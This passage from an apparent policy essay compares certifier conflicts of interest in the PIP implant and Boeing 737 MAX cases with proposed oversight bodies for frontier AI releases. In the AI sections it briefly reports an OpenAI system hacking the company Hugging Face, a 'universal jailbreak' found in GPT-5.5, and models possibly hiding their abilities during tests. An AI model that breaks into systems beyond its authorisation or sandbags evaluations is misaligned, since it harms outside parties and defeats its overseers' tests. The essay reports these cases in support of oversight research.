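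TÜV Rheinland's main failing was that it did not obtain information available to it. The fee may have contributed indirectly, since a certifier that arrives unannounced and demands invoices is less attractive to clients. But the judgment does not show that TÜV Rheinland knew about the industrial silicone and kept quiet to protect its income.

In December 2013 a French criminal court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud and sentenced him to four years in prison. Courts disagreed about whether PIP's certifier, TÜV Rheinland, was also responsible. In Schmitt's case, the EU court held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the rules of the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left the conditions for compensating patients to national law, and Germany's Federal Court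 of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. French courts reached conflicting decisions before the Paris Court of Appeal held in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent and owed compensation to some of the women.

Certifiers have little reason to be more careful when a penalty depends on the country where the patient sues and comes more than a decade after the audit.

### The 2017 regulation and its proposed revision

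The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which began to apply in May 2021, let manufacturers go on choosing and paying their notified bodies. It tightened the rules around that arrangement:

- Notified bodies and their staff may not design, make or sell the devices they assess, or advise the manufacturers. The pay of managers and assessors may not depend on the results. As a general rule, a lead auditor may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
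- Auditors must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples. For the highest-risk devices they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material match the number of finished devices. Schmitt had said that a similar check would have exposed PIP.
- Experts from the European Commission and other member states join the national authority in assessing an organisation that wants to become a notified body. One lenient country can no longer make that decision alone.
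- For certain high-risk implants, a panel of outside clinical experts can review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence. The notified body must consider the panel's opinion and justify any departure from it, but does not have to follow it.
- A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier refusals. This makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

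The EU had about 80 notified bodies for medical devices when the PIP scandal broke and has about 50 now. Joint assessments may have removed some of the weakest, but Brexit also removed the British ones, and the cost of meeting the new rules may have driven out others, so the drop is not evidence that the remaining bodies do better work. It is also too early to compare device safety before and after the regulation, because transitional rules let many older devices stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028 with certificates issued under the previous law.

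Manufacturers complained that certification had become slow and expensive and that useful devices were disappearing from the market. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision that would abolish the standard five-year limit on certificates and reduce some routine surveillance. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve it before it can take effect. Fixed renewal dates did not expose PIP, which stayed certified for over a decade, so losing them may do limited harm. Reducing surprise visits or checks on materials would be more serious, because those measures directly address how PIP deceived its auditors.

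### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which its delegated reviewers judge whether designs and test results meet FAA rules. The FAA chooses which decisions to delegate. One FAA office makes the remaining decisions and also supervises Boeing's reviewers.

The company seeking approval pays a delegated reviewer's salary, decides on promotions and can make the reviewer redundant, whereas a notified body risks losing the company as a client.

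A team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities investigated the 737 MAX and defended delegation in Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The team noted that most aviation authorities delegate, because it gives them expertise they would otherwise lack. It concluded that even extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the regulator stays engaged and supervises the work properly.

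Its chairman, Christopher Hart, also pointed to aviation's safety record. Over the previous five years, airliners had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, and only one airline passenger had died in the US in more than ten years. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* describes the FAA's historical record as excellent. This record also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, so it doesn't measure how much delegation contributed. But with so few fatal crashes, it is hard to argue that delegated review routinely produces dangerous aircraft.

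However, the shortage of government engineers that encourages delegation can also leave the FAA without specialists who would notice mistakes by Boeing's reviewers.

### How the 737 MAX software was approved

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. In March 2019, the same kind of fault triggered it four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

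The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the most detailed account of the approval. Democratic staff wrote it, which is a reason for some caution about what it emphasizes, but they drew on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. They found that important information repeatedly did not reach the FAA.

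| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot took over ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic" | Four delegated reviewers knew, but there is no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and a delegated reviewer agreed | No evidence that the reviewer passed this on |
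| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later Boeing asked to remove it from the pilots' manual | The FAA approved the removal. The officials responsible did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash |
| 2016 | A delegated reviewer raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The reviewer did not tell the FAA |
| 2017–2018 | Boeing knowingly delivered aircraft on which a warning about conflicting sensor readings did not work | A delegated reviewer knew but did not tell the FAA |

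The 2013 plan is the clearest example of a financial interest. The meeting minutes include a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted to keep costs down and spare airlines from training 737 pilots in a simulator. The reviewer who agreed to the plan was supposed to represent the FAA, which had strong reason to want the software examined closely.

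Not sharing the simulator result was a different kind of failure. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a problem within four seconds, so a test in which a professional pilot took over ten was highly relevant. But Boeing had no legal duty to share it, and the committee acknowledged that some of the reviewers' omissions broke no FAA regulation or guidance. A rule requiring disclosure would have addressed this regardless of who employed the reviewers.

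The 2016 concerns show that delegated reviewers could identify the right problem. Another reviewer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, which contributed to both crashes. Boeing had the necessary expertise, but its reviewers' doubts did not lead to an adequate design change.

### Pressure on reviewers and on FAA staff

In 2016, at the height of work on certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed its delegated reviewers. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. In the survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also heard of signs of undue pressure on engineers who made decisions for the FAA.

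A survey like this cannot show how often pressure changed a decision, since a reviewer may feel pressure and still refuse to sign. Reviewers who had adopted the company's priorities might also report no pressure. But the second figure matters for oversight because, if reviewers fear the consequences of reporting interference, the FAA cannot take their silence as evidence that no one is interfering.

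The House committee went further and accused the FAA of regulatory capture. Its evidence included cases in which FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists in Boeing's favor, for example over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 49% of respondents thought the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% cited fear of retribution as one reason colleagues did not report them.

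This evidence shows a troubling deference to Boeing, but it falls short of the proof Carpenter and Moss would require, because managers may sometimes have had sound technical reasons for disagreeing with their staff. If the committee was right, taking work back from Boeing would not have been enough, since managers could still have overruled government engineers who reached the correct conclusion.

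### What the FAA did not know or could not assess

Other failures had little to do with anyone's loyalty to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the certification documents were not kept up to date as MCAS changed and contained no assessment of it as a complete system. The information was spread across so many documents that it was hard to judge whether Boeing had shown full compliance. The FAA's board for pilot training did not fully know what MCAS did, partly because the draft manual no longer mentioned it.

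The rules for modified aircraft made this worse. Because the MAX was a new version of a 1967 design, Boeing could certify parts of it under older standards and did not have to reassess areas supposedly unaffected by the changes. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure. It worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with their combined effects, such as a crew facing several alarms at once.

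The FAA also lacked the staff to compensate for these gaps. Its Boeing office was short of resources, and some of its engineers had limited experience with key technical features of the aircraft. The FAA's certification staff included very few experts in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. Such experts might have questioned the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in software they had never heard of.

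In February 2021, the inspector general's report similarly found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established certification processes, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, AVweb reported. The report also found that the FAA still had no thorough system for overseeing Boeing's delegated staff and still struggled with limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021).

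Boeing's interest in a quick approval helps explain why it played down MCAS. The FAA accepted Boeing's description partly because it lacked information and expertise. Independent reviewers would have had less reason to keep quiet, but they might also have approved the software if they had worked from the same incomplete documents and lacked specialist knowledge of how pilots behave.

### The 2020 law and the expert panel

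Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. To protect delegated reviewers, the law requires the FAA to approve them individually and prohibits managers from interfering with their work. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical details, including systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the law also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling risks. These systems had previously been voluntary.

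The law also created an expert panel to examine how Boeing handled its delegated powers. Between March 2023 and February 2024 the panel drew on over 4,000 pages of documents, seven surveys and more than 250 interviews. Its report, published by the FAA as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its reviewers, leaving fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough. Some reviewers doubted that the company's reporting channels would protect people who raised concerns.

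A ban on interference does not fully protect reviewers. A manager who ranks a reviewer low can usually give some other reason, which the reviewer would have to prove false. Reviewers would be better protected if the managers whose projects they assess did not decide their pay or redundancy, though they would still work for Boeing.

The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA accepted them all, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). The panel had suggested that Boeing take six months to draw up an action plan, but the FAA's administrator cut this to 90 days. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for aviation, complained that interference was still occurring more than three years after the law passed (Office of Senator Cantwell, 2024).

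### Returning certificates to Boeing

The FAA has also had to decide who should inspect each aircraft as it leaves the factory. Each needs an airworthiness certificate, separate from the FAA's approval of the design, as Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* (2026) explains. The FAA took over this task for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems.

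In August 2023, FAA oversight officials asked their superiors to let Boeing start issuing these certificates again, according to an inspector general's report quoted in a Senate Commerce Committee document. Five months later, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight.

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's overall authorization for three years. Its criteria included whether Boeing had a policy against interfering with delegated reviewers and whether those reviewers could complete projects independently. The agency saw improvement in "most areas", according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). In July 2026 the agency returned the task to Boeing for all aircraft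 of both types. It said that over eight months it had seen comparable findings on production quality whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates (FAA, 2026).

Alternating weeks gave the FAA an unusually good comparison, because a general change in production quality would have affected both sets of inspections. But Boeing's reviewers knew that government inspectors would be back the following week and that the company's authority depended on the results, which may have made them more careful. Auditors in the Gujarat trial also worked more honestly under a system in which someone might repeat their measurements. The FAA will continue to inspect and audit production, but it could keep a direct comparison by issuing the certificates itself in a few randomly chosen weeks.

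These results also provide little evidence about delegated approval of designs. MCAS was part of the approved design, so an inspector checking that each aircraft matched that design would have found nothing wrong.

The 737 MAX 10, which the FAA approved on 20 October 2026, was the first airliner to go through design certification under all the requirements of the 2020 law. The process involved extra documentation of safety assessments and more evaluation of human factors, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). Meanwhile, the business aviation association NBAA (2025) reported that the FAA had expanded delegation by extending the ODA programme to some certification of airmen, a category that includes pilots.

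The MAX 10 has an improved system for detecting false readings like those that set off MCAS. According to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, existing MAX aircraft must have similar protection by October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash.

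## Who sits on, funds and appoints the boards that clear advanced AI

No US agency has to approve an advanced AI model before its developer releases it, whereas the FAA must approve the design of a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers on it. AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model, and governments have intervened case by case.

### Who can stop a release today

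Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have sometimes held back their own models. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its most capable model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It widened access in July, after the federal government signed off, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026). OpenAI delayed its newest model at the end of September over safety concerns, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026).

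The US government has also intervened without a licensing law. In June 2026 it used export controls to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before release. Both companies called these demands excessive, and Silicon Valley leaders complained that the government was acting ad hoc, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

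Members of Congress from both parties have proposed compulsory evaluations before release and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none of these bills has become law. California may go further, though its plans are still proposals. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

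### Committees inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It has the clearest power of any company body to stop a release, because it can order a halt under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. The committee's chairman at the time, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but not the company's.

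The foundation also owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring, so blocking a profitable model could reduce the foundation's wealth even if no committee member owned shares.

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) described how test results reached OpenAI's board at the time. A team of employees tested the models and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass cases on to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and nothing in OpenAI's safety framework protected members from removal. The board could overrule the chief executive, but it relied on people he had chosen for the information it needed to do so.

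OpenAI has revised its framework since 2024, so these appointment rules may have changed. Whatever the current rules, a committee that relies on company staff for its evidence may not learn of risks the staff don't report. The FAA had the power to reject Boeing's flight-control software, but that power was of little use while Boeing's reviewers did not share the worrying simulator result.

Caputo proposed that the board confirm appointments to the advisory group, that members have protection from removal, and that the company set aside money for safety work that doesn't depend on its growth. He accepted that this would slow decisions and take resources from other work. He also doubted that formal powers would be enough, because after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Altman returned within days and new directors replaced the board.

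Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors to the company's board but does not review individual models. Its members have no financial interest in the company, according to Caputo, and the directors it has appointed now hold a majority on the board. Anthropic said in 2023 that the sitting trustees elect new ones after consulting the company.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call the trust "genuinely innovative" but point out that its governing agreement is not public. Trustees serve one year at a time, and shareholders keep some power to override the trust's decisions. The short term matters more if the company can influence renewals than if fellow trustees alone decide them. Without the agreement, outsiders cannot tell how much influence the company has over renewals, or how many shareholders it would take to override the trust.

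Yoshino and Lemos recommend that AI companies set up independent bodies with funding that cannot be withdrawn, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for good cause, and published reasons for decisions. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about users' posts. The board has issued more than 200 binding decisions on whether Meta must leave a post up or take it down, and has made over 300 recommendations, of which Meta has adopted about 75% in whole or in part, by the board's own count. This record shows that a company will accept binding decisions from outsiders, at least when the stakes are low. Restoring one post costs Meta very little, but a blocked model could cost its developer a large share of a year's revenue, which would give the developer much more reason to weaken or ignore the board.

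Internal committees do sometimes reject uses of AI. Gadinis reports that Microsoft's reviewers of sensitive AI uses have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He acknowledges that the main weakness of such systems is that nobody independent checks whether a company followed its own procedure.

### Government testers and the EU's scientific panel

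Government laboratories test some models before release but cannot approve or block them. In the US, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing. It does not depend on developers for income, but it has very little money and is becoming closer to the White House, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

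The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has also served as acting director since then. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally.

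Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. The critics' fear is hard to test because the center's silence keeps outsiders from comparing what its staff found with what the government then did.

Gadinis reports that Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a "universal jailbreak" (a method of getting round the model's safeguards in general) and published the finding. This is some evidence that the institute is independent of developers, but weaker evidence that it is independent of ministers, who had no obvious reason to hide a flaw in an American product. In September 2026 the government appointed Jade Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to its AI taskforce (Cabinet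 Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The appointment gives ministers direct technical advice, but it also connects the institute more closely to the government's wider AI policy.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 creates a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The Commission selects the panel's members, who must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publicly declare their interests. The AI Office must run procedures to prevent and manage conflicts of interest.

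If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert. The Commission then decides how to respond. Since August 2026, its options have included asking a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fining a provider that doesn't comply.

These rules are stricter than the FDA's in one respect, because the AI Act requires panel members to be independent of the whole industry, while the FDA can grant waivers. The word "independent" still needs interpreting, since a professor may have no contract with a developer but run a laboratory on free computing time from one. A strict reading would exclude many such people. The Commission appoints the panel and decides whether to act on its alerts, so the panel is less protected from the Commission than from companies.

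### The plan for an industry-funded authority

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for brokerage firms. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first. It would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had proved itself, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations).

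Claims Journal reports that Hassabis wanted a board of independent technical experts to review the models and the federal government to oversee the whole standards body. He expected most of the money to come from industry. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him arguing that the body would need substantial funding to attract "world-class technical talent" and pay for large-scale testing.

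The White House was already considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's version. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the plan for federal oversight stalled.

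OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of a standards body. Nine days later, the technology publication The Information reported that the three companies planned to set one up without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had considered several well-known people as chief executive (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

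According to reports that Stan cites, the Authority would write rules for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reports did not cover what it could do to a company that ignored its standards. By early December there were no reports of a launch, and the companies did not appear to have named a chief executive or any governors.

Smaller developers may have reason to worry about who will write the standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. An expensive testing requirement could keep out newcomers while barely affecting companies the size of Google, a risk Stigler would have recognised. However, Cohere competes with the three founders, and they have not yet published a standard that anyone could check for this effect.

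### What FINRA has that the Authority lacks

Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and those that deal with the public must generally join it. FINRA's rules require its board to have more public governors than industry governors. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its governors for serious misconduct.

| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
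|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Member firms | The AI companies |
| Size of membership | Thousands of firms | Three founders |
| Majority of public governors | Required | No board announced |
| Government supervision | The SEC | None |
| Power to punish members | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | Not specified |

The Authority would therefore resemble FINRA most closely in its funding, which is the source of the conflict of interest. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it. That is probably too strong, since firms also have an interest in driving out competitors who damage the industry's reputation. But without a supervisor, nobody outside the Authority could reject a weak standard or hear a complaint that it had favoured a founder.

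Having few members makes dependence on industry money worse. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so losing one would barely affect its income. If three companies funded the Authority equally and one left, the Authority would lose a third of its income, along with access to that company's models. Nguyen and colleagues suggest tying funding and model access together in multi-year agreements, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either.

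FINRA's majority of public governors has a weakness too. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. For example, a public governor might later join the board of a company that does business with brokers, or begin to hope for a job in the industry.

A small drift toward industry among the public governors can matter a lot if the industry governors vote together. Suppose a board of 23 has 12 public governors and 11 industry governors, and all 11 industry governors want to weaken a rule. They need only one public governor's vote for a majority. If each public governor independently has a 10% chance of siding with them, the industry wins about 72% of the time.

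| Public and industry seats | Public votes industry needs | Industry wins if each public governor sides with it 10% of the time | ...or 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 11 | 1 | 72% | 99% |
| 15 and 8 | 4 | 6% | 70% |

A bare majority of public governors gives little protection against a united industry. A larger majority works well until public governors start siding with the industry, at which point most of the protection disappears. Rival AI companies may not vote together, particularly on a standard that would burden some more than others. They are most likely to agree when a proposal would slow them all down. The founders could reduce the risk by giving public governors a large majority, a single long term and a ban on working for members for several years after it.

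### The Super Intelligence Force

Bringing back government supervision would create another kind of dependence. Gadinis argues that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House. He says the Treasury's proposed body would report to a Treasury official, while Claims Journal says it would report to the SEC. Under his reading of the law, the president could dismiss either supervisor.

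President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his term for AI) on 4 October, a few days after six technology companies signed a voluntary safety pledge called the White House Accord. The Force coordinates federal policy and does not review models, but its recommendations could determine whether an approval board for AI ever gets legal powers.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. The outside participants are Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, a venture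 capitalist and former AI adviser to Trump.

Several of these people have worked in the technology industry. Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael was a senior executive at Uber, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Their former jobs suggest that the group as a whole is more familiar with investors' concerns than with those of consumers or workers, though they do not prove a current financial stake. Trump said the Force would coordinate the government's contacts with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, but none of the members named so far represents them.

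Clayton has more directly relevant experience because he chaired the SEC, which oversees FINRA, during Trump's first term. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen expects him to give the companies implicit approval for a self-regulatory organisation. Nguyen also expects the task force to assess whether such a body needs government enforcement behind it.

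The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff. At its first official meeting, it commissioned the president's science and technology council to study AI risks (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The reported charter covers the possible harm from excessive regulation and whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. Democrats in Congress objected that a task force is no substitute for enforceable rules.

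Ferguson's seat raises the most specific question about independence. The FTC, which he chairs, is investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers broke laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and it intends to seek testimony from senior executives, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The agency started work before OpenAI disclosed in July that its systems had hacked another company, Hugging Face. Ferguson attended the signing of the Accord on 29 September, the FTC confirmed the investigation the next day, and within days he had joined the Force.

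Ferguson's position is closer to an appearance issue than a financial conflict, because in one role he is meant to help keep American AI ahead and in the other he may have to punish the companies responsible for that lead. There is no suggestion that he would gain financially from either job. Holding both roles could also be useful, since evidence from the investigation could help the Force learn which safeguards failed. Ferguson is not an obvious friend of the companies either. He has suggested that they should be liable for harm their products cause, and Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of companies asking for safety rules while seeking exemptions from competition law.

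Austin worries more about the administration's leverage over the companies than about leniency toward them. The Accord encourages the companies to meet regularly and agree on safety standards, which competition law might otherwise make risky. But the Accord is voluntary, and the administration could still bring an antitrust case against cooperation it dislikes. Austin notes that Trump had earlier threatened frontier developers with the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development down.

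This is a serious problem for the planned Authority. A safety board must sometimes recommend a delay, and if three competitors agree to delay their products, antitrust officials investigate such agreements. Even governors fully independent of the companies might hesitate to recommend a pause that the White House opposed. Ferguson could hand the investigation to someone else at the FTC or withdraw from the Force's discussions of the companies involved, but neither step would reduce the president's influence over the agency. Only a law defining which safety cooperation is legal would give the Authority's governors much protection.

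### Separating the money for standards from the money for testing

Nguyen and colleagues would let the industry pay for part of the system but keep it away from the most sensitive part. They divide the work into three:

- Standards: "neutral, non-industry money" would pay for deciding what counts as safe and what counts as tested.
- Equipment: developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that produces AI benchmarks.
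- Evaluation: institutions with a record of public-interest work would test the models. The research organisation RAND, for example, could contribute expertise in national security, and the Center for Democracy & Technology expertise in civil rights.

The division between standards and testing tools follows from a reasonable view of where influence does most harm. A lenient standard benefits every developer for as long as it lasts, while all its users can inspect a testing tool. But evaluators tend to measure what their tools can measure, so a company that paid for excellent cyber tests and poor tests of deception would affect the results without changing the standard.

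The plan also needs a source of neutral money. Governments could provide it, but CAISI's small budget and closeness to the White House show the drawbacks. Another option is a levy like the one used in US accounting. Since 2002, listed companies have had to pay a fee that helps fund the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting standards. The money comes from industry, but a company cannot stop paying because it dislikes a rule. A similar levy on frontier developers would not meet the strict test that Nguyen and colleagues set, but it would remove most of the danger that concerns them. It would also require an act of Congress.

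They would reserve seats on the oversight body for allied governments and public interest groups. They argue that without these members, regulators in Brussels or Tokyo will be reluctant to accept an American industry's judgement, and nobody will examine effects on jobs or privacy. In his October article, Nguyen proposed a weaker version in which the AI companies would be the core members. A second class of members, including public interest groups, government laboratories, and banks and health-care firms that use AI, would advise on standards and could take a rejected proposal to a government overseer.

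Advice without a vote leaves the companies in control, and the overseer would again answer to the president. The other members would also have their own interests. A bank wants models that are cheap and that criminals cannot use to attack it. Public interest groups may take money from developers, just as many patient groups at the FDA take it from drug companies, so reserved seats would need a rule on disclosing and limiting such donations. Even with these faults, outside members could publish their objections, so the public would know what the companies had refused to do.

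### A standards board outside White House control

Gadinis would limit the influence of both the companies and the president, using the international accounting standards board as his model. The accounting profession set up that board's predecessor in London in 1973, and for 25 years it was what he calls a "club". The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it, with full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, has held a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

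For AI, a similar board would write the requirements, and independent auditors would check that developers met them. A president who disliked a requirement could not dismiss the board members who wrote it. A veto shared among regulators from several countries would also be harder for one government to abuse.

The history of accounting raises two difficulties. The club reformed to get something it wanted from the SEC, and no regulator has yet offered AI companies a comparable reward for giving up control. If the White House remains opposed to compulsory rules, pressure to reform would have to come from the EU, California, insurers or large customers. Formal independence also does not stop political pressure. Companies that could not control FASB, which has a similar design, persuaded politicians to oppose its plan to make them count stock options as an expense. FASB dropped the plan in 1994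 after the US Senate passed a resolution against it by 88 votes to nine.

Accounting boards also have an easier subject, because they decide how to report transactions that everyone broadly understands. Nguyen and colleagues warn that there is no settled science of testing frontier models and that early evaluations should be trusted only provisionally. Even an independent board could write a bad standard if nobody knows how to measure the danger.

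### The scientists' letter and calls for public representation

In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a new body to set industry-wide containment standards and to register and publish serious safety incidents. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, and that developers should at first isolate models from outside networks and place them under independent supervision, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart.

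Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thinks the recent incidents mainly point to engineering mistakes, not a threat to human existence. This addresses the signatories' wider fears more than their proposal, because containment standards and incident registers, both used in aviation, are ordinary ways to reduce engineering mistakes. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said the AI Act was already suited to handling the risks. She may be right about models sold in Europe, but many of the recent incidents happened during testing, before any sale.

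A panel of scientists can't settle through expertise alone how much risk people should accept in return for AI's benefits. Altman has said the world should accept "some bad things happening" for those benefits. Austin objects that nobody elected him to make that choice, and wants governance that is representative, transparent and accountable. She cites polls in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

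Polls like these are good evidence that the public wants somebody other than the companies to set standards, but a board can't use them to decide what to do about a specific flaw in a specific model. Ordinary citizens or their representatives could help set the acceptable level of risk in advance, and experts could then judge whether a model meets it. The FDA combines these tasks when it asks one committee to weigh a drug's benefits against its harms, so the committee's public members have to give their views during a technical argument. Separating the tasks would also make it easier to decide which members need to be independent and which should openly represent a group.

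### Finding experts without ties to the developers

All of these proposals need people who can test a frontier model properly, and Nguyen and colleagues consider such people the scarcest resource. Most of this expertise is now in private companies. Policy expertise is easier to find outside them. Three of the four advisers that Random Lengths News names from California's expert group work at universities or research institutes. But someone who can design a good law may not be able to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test.

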